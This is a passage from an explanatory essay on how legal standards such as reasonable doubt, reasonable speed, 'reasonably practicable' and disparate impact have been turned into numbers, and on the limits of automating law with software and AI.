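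Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute suggests concentrating instead on procedure, meaning what an army does to protect civilians before an attack and how it investigates harm to them afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, which discusses the survey's philosophical consequences, questions whether experts who disagree so widely can give practical guidance, and proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. An advantage of these proposals is that investigators can check whether a commander looked for a safer time to attack, even if they could never agree on how many deaths would be acceptable. The commander must still make the decision, however, and conscientious hawks and doves may decide differently.

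Disagreement among experts makes a fixed number more desirable, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone can calculate the right one. Whoever sets the number has to justify it by their authority to choose for others, as when Alexy leaves ties to an elected legislature. An army or a software company does not gain that authority by picking a figure where the experts could not agree.

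## What happened when the law itself put a number on a standard?

Legislatures, courts and regulators have authority to choose for other people, and have sometimes used it to put a number on an open standard. These numbers differ in legal force. A final answer decides the case whatever else is true. A presumption decides it unless somebody gives a good enough reason to decide otherwise. A safe harbour protects people on one side of the number, while people on the other side may still argue that they acted properly. Five examples from American and British law only partly support the idea that final answers fail first because they can't adjust to unforeseen cases.

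### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

An American criminal court may convict only if the prosecution proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold formula puts the required probability of guilt at 10/11, or about 91 percent.

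Blackstone's ratio could also describe how many errors of each kind a court makes, and a threshold of 10/11 does not guarantee that ratio. Suppose that 900 defendants are each 98 percent likely to be guilty and another 100 are each 80 percent likely. A court using that threshold convicts the first group, including about 18 innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 80 guilty ones. That is about four wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, rather than the ten in Blackstone's ratio. If prosecutors brought only cases in which the defendant was 95 percent likely to be guilty, the same threshold would produce about 50 wrongful convictions per thousand defendants and no wrongful acquittals.

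Judges disagree when they try to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt." In *United States v. Fatico*, a 1978 case, Judge Jack Weinstein asked the other judges of his New York federal court what probability the phrase meant to them. Among those who gave a figure, the answers ranged from 76 to 95 percent. By the threshold formula, a judge who requires 76 percent treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who requires 95 percent treats it as nineteen times as bad.

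Giving every jury the same threshold of 91 percent would remove that variation. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued against giving jurors such a number in *Trial by Mathematics*, a 1971 article mainly about a proposal to have jurors combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Tribe accepted that society knowingly tolerates the conviction of some innocent people, but he distinguished this from a jury convicting a particular defendant after measuring its own doubt at 9 percent. In Tribe's view, asking jurors to be as certain as they can be protects defendants and shows respect for them, and an official figure for acceptable doubt would destroy both benefits.

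Tribe also objected that jurors using Bayes' theorem need a starting probability of guilt, and an honest one might be well above zero, which conflicts with the presumption of innocence. He added that numerical evidence may crowd out other evidence. A juror who hears that only one person in a thousand has a matching palm print may forget to ask whether somebody planted the print. These are good reasons for keeping Bayes' theorem away from juries, but they apply less to a numeric threshold for conviction, since a judge could tell jurors to be 91 percent sure without telling them how to assess the probability of guilt.

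The argument about acknowledged doubt does concern the threshold, but it fails if jurors already convict when they are about 91 percent sure, because withholding the figure would then save no innocent person. The wording protects defendants only if jurors who hear "beyond reasonable doubt" demand more certainty than jurors who hear a number.

In 1985 the psychologists Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested each kind of instruction in two experiments. Mock jurors decided civil disputes under one of three standards of proof. Some received the legal definition of the standard, and others received a figure: 51 percent for "preponderance of the evidence", 71 percent for "clear and convincing evidence" and 91 percent for "beyond a reasonable doubt". Jurors given the figures found for the plaintiff less often as the standard became stricter, as they should, but the legal definitions generally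 did not have that effect. This is evidence that the traditional words do not have the effect Tribe wanted. However, the results come from invented civil cases in which nobody faced prison, and they do not rebut the moral objection to convicting people on a stated level of doubt.

Courts have mostly sided with Tribe. In *McCullough v. State*, a Nevada trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was at about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1983, holding that the concept is qualitative and that putting a number on it might lower the prosecution's burden. The judge's number probably did lower it, since it was below every figure the New York judges gave.

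### When higher courts forbid rules

The US Supreme Court has taken a similar position on police searches. Officers generally need "probable cause" to search a car, meaning a fair probability that they will find evidence of a crime. In 2003 the Court called this standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, treats such statements as orders in which a higher court chooses a standard and forbids lower courts to turn it into rules.

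Florida's supreme court violated such an order in a case about a drug-sniffing dog. It required prosecutors to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of those records, and evidence of the dog's performance in the field and its handler's experience. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this checklist because, as with the city's hard limits on safety and privacy, strong evidence on one item could not make up for a gap in another.

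In *eBay v. MercExchange*, the trial court adopted principles that would deny a large class of patent holders an injunction, an order that an infringer stop using their invention. The appeals court adopted a general rule in favour of granting injunctions. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and told judges to weigh four factors case by case. Afterwards, at least three federal appeals courts dropped an old presumption that infringing a patent or copyright causes irreparable harm.

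Without a ban of this kind, standards tend to turn into rules by themselves. Coenen imagines a fairground ride open to anyone "mature enough to ride". If one decision turns away a twelve-year-old and another admits a similar thirteen-year-old, people soon treat thirteen as the age limit. A ban can slow this but not stop it, since people learn something from every decided case about how the next one will go. A judge moves the standard a long way towards a rule by admitting a girl "because she is a teenager", but barely moves it by admitting her because she seems sensible, all things considered.

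Coenen argues that these bans reduce over-inclusion and under-inclusion and leave trial judges freer. But they also prevent lower courts from trying out rules that the Supreme Court might learn from, and they may produce only the appearance of uniformity, because every court recites the same words while reaching different results. Coenen therefore wants lower courts to assume that they may develop rules unless the Supreme Court has clearly told them not to.

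### Montana's speed law

Montana's highest court faulted the state's "reasonable and prudent" speed law for having no numeric limit. According to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, an article from the local radio station KMPT, the law applied from 1955 until the national 55 mph limit arrived in 1974, and returned in 1995 after Congress lifted that limit. Like the Iowa law of 1954, it required drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions, which in Montana included the state of their brakes and the weight of the vehicle.

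On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour. The road was dry and almost empty, but it was also narrow, with hills, curves, no shoulders and an occasional frost heave. The officer considered 85 too fast for that stretch but did not say what speed would have been reasonable, and two juries convicted Stanko.

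Judges on the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been reasonable there. "I cannot give you a number," he replied. They asked how fast somebody could safely assume they could drive on a clear, dry interstate in a sound car, and he said it depended on the conditions and on an officer's discretion. About 190 officers patrolled the roads, and they had no guidelines for when a speed became illegal.

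Trieweiler (1998), in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko*, wrote for the majority that the speed provision was void for vagueness because a person of ordinary intelligence could not tell what speed was a crime, and because the legislature had left a basic question of policy to police officers, judges and juries. The statute listed the relevant factors but did not weight or rank them. Working out a safe speed would have required calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they post a sign.

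KMPT reports that the court decided *State v. Stanko* by a 4–3 vote. Regnier, one of the dissenters, proposed a narrower test, which asked first whether the law reached any constitutionally protected conduct, and then whether it was reasonably clear as applied to the conduct at issue. The state had argued that Stanko's driving was plainly illegal, so he could not challenge the law by pointing to harder cases. The majority answered that driving 85 mph in a car in good condition on a dry, empty road was not plainly illegal, which seems right, since the officer himself could say only that it was too fast.

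One court demands a number for drivers, while another forbids one for police searches. One reason for the difference is that drivers have to choose a speed before anyone judges it, and can be criminally prosecuted if they choose wrongly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Montana court left in place the state's laws against careless and reckless driving, which are also standards. Trieweiler objected only to punishing people for speed alone without telling them what speed was too fast. Drivers can read their speed off a dial, but no dial measures carelessness, so a demand for a number there would be much harder to meet.

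The legislature adopted numeric limits the following year. The Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* sets the limit on ordinary highways outside towns at 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night, with 10 more allowed for overtaking on a two-lane road in a marked passing zone. It also keeps the old standard, so people driving below the limit must still go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent" under the conditions. A driver doing 50 in dense fog can therefore still break the law, and could repeat Stanko's complaint that nobody had told them what speed was legal. Drivers in good weather, who are the majority, now know what speed is legal.

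### "Reasonably practicable" in British safety law

In Britain, the number and the standard developed side by side. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed him. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Coal Board had to prove that defence and lost because it did not. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could omit the precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

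This tilts the Hand formula towards safety. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the phrase "reasonably practicable" to employers in general. Asquith spoke of a computation but gave no figures. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), later supplied some, first for nuclear power stations, after a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, and then for industry in general in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

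HSE divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a year. A risk above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have it imposed on them, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below about 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk between these levels is tolerable only if the employer has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

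HSE also has figures for the middle band. It valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001 prices. Suppose a guardrail would cut the annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 50 workers over 20 years. It would prevent 0.1 deaths on average, a benefit worth £100,000. Under the Hand formula, an employer could refuse to pay £250,000 for it. But HSE's guidance mentions multiplying the benefit by a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, a figure it took from the Sizewell inquiry. At a factor of 3, the employer would have to spend up to £300,000. For risks to the public, the guidance mentions a factor of about 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high.

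HSE says that it has no formula for choosing the factor in a given case. None of the bands is a true safe harbour. An employer whose workers face a risk of 1 in 5,000 is well inside the tolerable band but still breaks the law by refusing to install a cheap guardrail. The duty applies even in the lowest band, although inspectors will rarely press for more precautions there. HSE also acknowledges that the upper limits rarely matter, because most industries do much better.

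The limits have caused few injustices because they decide few cases. Most decisions depend on good practice in the trade and on judgement about what is grossly disproportionate. The European Commission challenged the phrase "reasonably practicable" itself, arguing that EU law required employers to ensure safety without that qualification. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not proved its claim.

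Although these figures decide little, they do prevent an employer from defending a 1 in 500 chance of death each year by showing that safety would be very expensive. Their weakness is that an employer may read "tolerable" as permission to stop there. British law deals with this by keeping the general duty in force below the limit, as Montana does for drivers. The low ceiling on civilian deaths would work in much the same way and has the same weakness.

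### The four-fifths rule

American employment law uses a screening figure that later took on a different role in software. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law without meaning to discriminate. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. A claim now has three steps. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer may show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker may then show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

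Almost any hiring test favours one group slightly, so agencies needed a way to decide which cases to pursue. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, the agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hired half of its male applicants, hiring less than 40 percent of its female applicants would generally count as such evidence.

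The agencies did not treat the figure as decisive in either direction, and three invented employers show why:

| Employer | Men hired | Women hired | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 0.67 |
| B | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 |
| C | 99 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.81 |

Employer A fails, although its difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Employer B passes, although a gap of 500 would almost never occur by chance. Employer C also passes, although it rejects women twenty times as often as men. The guidelines therefore made exceptions for small samples and for smaller differences that were both statistically and practically significant.

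*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) confirmed that failing the four-fifths test does not settle a case. New Haven had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because few minority candidates would have been promoted. Minority candidates had passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court still ruled against the city, because a statistical gap alone was not a strong basis for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact claim. The city could have defended the exam if it was job-related and there was no better alternative.

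Computer scientists adopted the figure without most of this procedure. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact if one group's rate of favourable outcomes was no more than 80 percent of the other's, and proposed ways of altering data to remove it. The "disparate impact" metric in IBM's widely used toolkit AI Fairness 360 computes the same ratio. Developers can apply it to loans, school admissions or anything else with a yes-or-no outcome, although the guidelines were about employment.

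In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Watkins, McKenna and Chen argued that fairness researchers had mistaken a rule of thumb from employment law for the legal test and written it into software used well beyond hiring. The criticism is sound. The ratio bears on only part of the first step of a disparate-impact claim, and does not measure whether a practice is job-related or whether a better one exists. A developer can adjust a system until its ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.81 and report that it has no disparate impact, without having considered either question. The ratio is still useful as a warning, provided that somebody investigates low values and does not assume that high values rule out a problem.

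New York City began enforcing its law on automated hiring tools in 2023. The law requires employers to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios and to publish the results, but it sets no pass mark.

The guidelines are now unlikely to stay in force much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion issued on 9 June, concludes that they are unlawful. Its main argument is that liability for unequal effects, regardless of intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race so that their figures look right, and it cites New Haven's exam as an example. It also objects to the burden of proving that a test is valid, for which the guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method. The Office of Legal Counsel would instead presume that hiring practices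 are job-related, so an employer would lose only if a practice was irrational or arbitrary.

The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. The change took effect on 31 July and has little practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposed withdrawal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC noted that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

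Disparate impact itself remains in the statute, because Congress wrote the three steps into it in 1991. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and it relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that Justice Scalia wrote only for himself. The Department and the computer scientists' critics both worry that people manage a ratio instead of examining a practice. But Watkins and colleagues want developers to consider more of the legal inquiry, while the Department wants employers to face less of it.

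### Federal sentencing

The most ambitious attempt to replace judgement with numbers was in federal criminal courts. *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law* (Covey, 2016) describes how little law governed sentencing before then. A statute set a maximum sentence, and the judge chose any sentence up to that limit, guided by broad aims such as retribution and deterrence. Parole officials later decided how much of the sentence the prisoner would serve. In the early 1970s a federal judge, Marvin Frankel, called this "a regime of unreasoned, unconsidered caprice". He complained that similar people received widely different sentences for similar crimes, and that judges disagreed even on whether a given fact should raise or lower a sentence.

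Congress responded in 1984 by abolishing federal parole and creating a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987. Under the guidelines, a judge calculates one of 43 offence levels, adding points for facts such as the weight of drugs or the size of a fraud, and places the defendant in one of six categories of criminal history. The level and category identify a cell in a 258-cell grid, and each cell gives a sentencing range in months. Judges originally had to sentence within the range unless the case had some feature that the commission had not adequately considered.

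The guidelines may have made judges' sentences more alike. Covey cites a study by James Anderson and colleagues in which the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent to 11 percent in the early years. Other studies found that racial disparities grew, and one attributed this to mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress had set separately. Covey finds no clear proof that federal sentences became less unequal overall.

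Covey goes further and argues, too strongly, that any gain in uniformity (treating like cases alike) must reduce proportionality (treating different cases differently). Suppose that two judges, deciding more or less at random, give small-time couriers and gang leaders anything from two to eight years. A rule of two years for couriers and eight for leaders would improve both uniformity and proportionality. The conflict begins when the grid leaves out a difference that matters, such as whether a courier acted under threat.

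The Supreme Court ended the binding sentencing guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had found that Freddie Booker possessed 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, which, with his record, meant a range of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that he had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. That raised the range to 360 months to life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months. The Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial because the binding increase rested on facts that no jury had found beyond reasonable doubt. It did not object to the numbers themselves. It struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory, so judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they may sentence outside it.

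In the years before the decision, about seven in ten federal sentences fell within the range. By the mid-2010s fewer than half did, although prosecutors had requested many of the lower sentences. The commission reported in 2019 that sentences had come to depend more on which judge imposed them in most of the 30 cities it studied. Still, the ranges strongly influence sentencing. Appeals courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and judges start from the range even when they depart from it.

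A 1986 statute set a minimum sentence of five years in prison for 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the commission built the same 100-to-1 ratio into the guidelines. From 1995 onwards, the commission said the ratio was unjustified. In 2007, after *Booker*, the Supreme Court held that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio, but judges still could not go below the statutory minimums. Congress did not change the statutory ratio until 2010, when it lowered it to about 18 to 1.

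### Did the flexible numbers last longer?

| Number | Legal force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 percent for reasonable doubt | None | Courts kept the words |
| Montana's 70 mph by day | Final answer above the limit, with the standard still in force below it | In place since 1999 |
| British risk bands | Guides to the outer limits, with the standard still in force inside them | In use for decades |
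| Four-fifths in hiring | Presumption for enforcement agencies | Agencies began to drop the guidelines in 2026 |
| Federal sentencing ranges | Nearly final until 2005, a starting point since | Still in use, with less effect |

How binding each number was explains some of this. The sentencing ranges survived *Booker* only because the Court made them advisory, and the British bands have lasted partly because they leave most decisions to the standard. But Montana's limit settles the matter for anyone who exceeds it and has caused little trouble, while the four-fifths rule was flexible from the start and is the one now in danger. The 100-to-1 ratio was also binding, and it stayed in the statute for 24 years even though the government's own experts rejected it. A number's survival is therefore poor evidence that it was a good one, since it may have lasted only because changing it required an act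 of Congress.

What people disagree about probably matters as much as the number's legal force. People who disagree about whether a highway limit should be 65 or 75 mostly agree on what the limit is for. Opponents of the four-fifths rule object to holding employers liable for unequal effects at all, so no other fraction would satisfy them. *Booker* was about who had to find the facts, so the Court would also have objected to a binding grid with better numbers.

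A number also works better when it covers only the part of a standard that it suits. Montana's limit covers speeds that are too high even in good weather and leaves drivers to judge how fast to go in fog. The British limits cover risks that hardly anyone would defend. The sentencing grid was meant to cover nearly everything relevant to punishment, so it needed figures for many differences on which people had no settled view.

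A numeric rule can also lose its flexibility when other people copy the number. The agencies that used the four-fifths rule could look at sample sizes, ask for an explanation and drop the matter. A program that only checks whether a ratio is below 0.8 can't do any of this. It will also keep returning the same result after the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, unless someone changes the code.

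## Would enough data and computing turn every standard into a rule?

The lawmakers in these examples chose one number for many different cases, partly because detailed rules are expensive to write. Montana's daytime limit of 70 applies in both June sunshine and a January crosswind, because no legislature could study every road in every condition. Kaplow's account of costs implies that lawmakers should write more detailed rules as information gets cheaper. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) take this idea to its limit, predicting that big data and AI will produce a new kind of law, the micro-directive, with the benefits of both rules and standards and the costs of neither.

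### A speed limit for each driver

Under a micro-directive, the legislature enacts only a goal, such as safe and quick journeys. Software then predicts what conduct would best serve that goal in each situation and sends each citizen a precise instruction when they need it. A driver's dashboard might show a speed limit of 68 on a clear afternoon and 35 on the same road in fog. The law looks like a standard to the legislature but like a rule to the driver. Casey and Niblett's 2019 essay *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* compares a yield sign to a standard and a stop sign to a "clunky rule". Traffic lights that adjust to the traffic are an early step towards a micro-directive.

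With such a system, Rudy Stanko would have known what speed was legal on that stretch of road in Montana. It would also prohibit driving 50 in dense fog and allow 60 on an empty, straight road at noon.

But Casey and Niblett acknowledge that software can't compute the best speed until somebody defines "best". Lawmakers can now enact "55 miles per hour" or "drive reasonably" without saying whether they want fewer accidents, shorter journeys or cleaner air. An algorithm that only minimised accidents would set the limit at zero. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide beforehand how to balance travel time, accidents, pollution and fuel, and "insert specific weights" for each.

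A small calculation shows how much depends on those weights. Suppose that an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, and that the expected cost of accidents per mile rises with the square of the speed, reaching about 17 cents at 60 miles per hour. The total cost of driving a mile at speed v is then

20/v + kv²,

where k is about 0.000046. This is lowest when v³ = 20/(2k), which gives a speed of 60. If the legislature decides that injuries matter twice as much as it first said, k doubles and the best speed falls to about 48. Better data on roads and brakes would improve the estimate of how many people get hurt at each speed, but it would not tell the legislature how many minutes of delay an injury is worth.

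Data and computing reduce ignorance of fact, but they don't solve Hart's other problem, which is that lawmakers have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee. Suppose the town with the park states its goal as quiet and measures it in decibels. The software would admit a silent electric lorry and turn away a crying baby. Casey and Niblett define an error as an application of the law that fails to achieve its objective, so neither result would count as one. The software has no data showing that decibels were a poor proxy for what the town wanted, so a person has to notice it.

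Casey and Niblett think the technology would make lawmakers state their value judgments openly. That would be a gain, because voters could then object to the weight on injuries. But legislatures often write "reasonable" because no particular weight has majority support, and in those cases there may be no goal to give the software.

### Learning the goal from past cases

A legislature could try to avoid stating a goal by having a system learn from court decisions. Given thousands of verdicts on whether a speed was reasonable, the system would predict how a court would rule on a new case. Nobody would have to choose a weight, since the old verdicts would imply one.

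The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt objects to this in *Code-Driven Law: Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past* (2020). A system trained on past decisions applies them to ever more cases, including some in which a court might have changed its mind. Before 1932, a system trained on accidents at sea might well have learned that a careful tug owner did not need a radio, because few owners had one. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand's court held the owners liable despite that custom.

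Human judges also follow precedent, and developers can retrain a system on new decisions. So the objection depends on whether courts keep making new decisions independently. If the system settles every dispute and is retrained on its own output, there are no independent decisions to compare with the old verdicts. If courts still hear some of the cases, including a few that are easy for the system, their judgments can show where the system is out of date.

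### Changing the standard to suit the machine

*The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes another way standards could turn into rules. Sheppard argues that people can also change the law until machines are good enough to apply it, whereas most writers ask when machines will be good enough to do what courts do. In his extreme example, a society that agrees to settle every lawsuit by spinning a wheel of fortune could automate its courts at once, because the technology already exists and costs very little.

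Nobody will adopt the wheel, but a legal standard can be changed in less obvious ways. Lawyers already disagree about whether reasonable care means average conduct, precautions that pass Hand's test, conduct that fits the community's conventions, or conduct that is morally right. Some of these readings are much harder to program than others. Sheppard expects people who want automation to favour fringe readings that work like formulas, especially the one that equates reasonable with average.

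Suppose a highway authority adopts that reading for fog. Its sensors show that drivers average 50 on a foggy stretch where 35 would be safe, so the system approves driving at 50. Insurers and lawyers begin to advise their clients accordingly. After some years, most people use "reasonable" to mean whatever the system approves, so it becomes hard to argue that the system is wrong. Tobia's surveys suggest that this would change the word's meaning, since people usually put the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal.

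Sheppard's argument is a thought experiment, but the four-fifths rule is a partial real-world example, since fairness software turned a screening figure into the definition of disparate impact. Sheppard also thinks the danger may pass, because the more demanding readings become easier to program as technology improves, and mainstream readings could return to favour. However good the machines became, though, a system that replaced jurors would still take away one of the few occasions on which ordinary citizens deliberate together and decide what the law requires.

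### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

If data and computing could turn standards into rules, a norm that is already a rule should be easy to automate. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a file of the speed limits along the route.

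The researchers divided them into three groups. One had to enforce "the letter of the law" and another the law's intent. The third worked from a detailed written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, and heard it explained in person.

All the students had the same data from a single commute of about an hour. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, reports that their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. Some students in the "letter of the law" group found that their programs issued far more tickets than any police officer would.

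An invented drive shows how this can happen. Suppose the limit is 55 and the sensor records the car's speed once a second. The car is above 55 for 600 seconds, split into 12 stretches. Seven of these last at least 30 seconds. The car passes 60 in two of them but never reaches 65.

| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 600 |
| Each stretch above 55 | 12 |
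| Each stretch above 55 that lasts at least 30 seconds | 7 |
| Each stretch in which the car passes 60 | 2 |
| The whole drive, if the car passes 60 at any point | 1 |
| Each stretch in which the car passes 65 | 0 |

If the sensor took ten readings a second, the first figure would rise to 6,000 with no change in the driving. The rule "do not exceed 55" does not define how long an offence lasts, and no definition was needed when an officer with a radar gun took one reading and wrote one ticket. The rule also does not specify a tolerance. Police commonly ignore the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit, and they have some reason to, since the Prius broke the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

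The students had no legal training and nobody had to pay the tickets, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a competent agency would go wrong. It does show that a precise number can leave much undecided. A written specification can settle what the number leaves open, but whoever writes it then decides how severe the law is. The researchers concluded that a body with authority to make rules should write the specification and that its code should be open to inspection. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the one who said yes wanted a secret exception for herself.

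### When a rule relies on leniency

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the same four researchers, argues more generally that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient and use discretion. Enforcing every violation therefore changes the law even if its text stays the same.

For example, if somebody speeds to work every day and gets a $200 ticket once in 500 trips, speeding costs them an average of 40 cents a trip. A system that catches them every time raises this to $200. A legislature that wanted the old level of deterrence would have to lower the fine. It might also have to raise the speed limit if it had chosen 55 mph expecting police to enforce 62.

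Hartzog and colleagues propose that anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve or add human inefficiency at another. A city with cameras that detect every speeding car could require an officer to review each case before a ticket goes out. This review helps the driver with the bleeding passenger, whose reason for speeding no camera records. It is less suitable for ordinary tolerance, because officers may excuse some kinds of driver more readily than others. A written margin treats everyone alike, and red-light cameras often have one, a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

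Baseball offers a more recent test, with professional engineers and plenty of money. When a batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. The rulebook defines the box precisely, from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Major League Baseball nevertheless spent seven years working out how to automate the decision. The rulebook also makes the umpire the final judge, so the zone players knew had always combined the written definition with umpires' habits. The zone that the machine enforced in 2025 differed from the rulebook's.

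The league also had to decide how much to use the machine. It tried having the machine call every pitch, but only 8 percent of players and coaches and 23 percent of fans preferred that in a 2024 survey. The most popular choice in both groups was for umpires to make the calls and for teams to appeal to the machine. The league adopted this arrangement. It reverses the usual one, because a human makes the routine decisions and the machine decides the appeals.

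Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement system is better seen as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. Fans praised the machine for making "correct" calls even though it used a different zone from the rulebook's. Sheppard fears the same will happen to reasonable care. In baseball it does little harm, because any zone is fair enough if both teams know it and face the same one. But a definition of reasonable speed that favours drivers is still unfair to pedestrians even when everybody knows it.

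### Adding a lawyer to the team

These results suggest automating only clear laws and putting a lawyer on the programming team, as many scholars recommend. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested both remedies in *Code-ifying the Law*, using an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that had some definite parts and some open ones. Fifteen teams each turned the excerpt into a tool that asks a member of the public for information and shows how the law applies to them. Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and an advanced law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work.

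The tools mostly gave incorrect legal advice and made the law seem stricter than it is, even when the team included somebody with legal training. The participants did not notice the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident that their tools would be useful.

Escher and colleagues blame different habits of reasoning. Computer scientists learn to work within a fixed set of rules and ignore whatever lies outside it, while lawyers learn to consider a law's purpose and consequences. Suppose a law lets bankrupt people keep the tools they reasonably need for work. A programmer who wants a yes-or-no question might ask, "Could you do your job without this?" A gardener could in theory cut every lawn by hand, so the answer for the mower is yes, and the program would require the gardener to give it up. A lawyer on the team may sense that this is wrong but be unable to suggest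 a better question that the program can use.

The lawyers were students and there were only six mixed teams, so the study can't show that lawyers never help. Experienced partners with months to work and real cases to test might do much better. But agencies with far larger budgets have made similar mistakes. In Colorado's benefits system, people applying for food assistance were asked whether they were "beggars", a word that appears nowhere in the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

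AI systems can now do the programming, but a translation that looks correct can still be wrong. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into a formal logic of obligations and permissions. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those imposed a duty on the wrong people. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models program much better, so these errors may no longer be typical. But better programming would not settle how long one speeding offence lasts, because the text contains no answer to translate.

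### Dividing the law between code and judgement

Several proposals from 2026 no longer try to code the whole law, only its definite parts, and they leave the open-textured terms to someone or something else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports Australian commentators' view that programmers can easily code only prescriptive rules, and that a person has to decide wherever a provision calls for judgement. Wiles likewise wants to formalise only the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable.

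Heydari and Leowald (2026) work out this division in the most detail in *Closing the Loop*. In their system, a language model translates legal texts into a formal language, and a separate program checks the result. For what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines and tax calculations, the system can prove that an answer follows from the coded rules. For proportionality and reasonableness, it can check only an argument's structure, such as whether the argument discusses every affected right and whether each step follows from the last.

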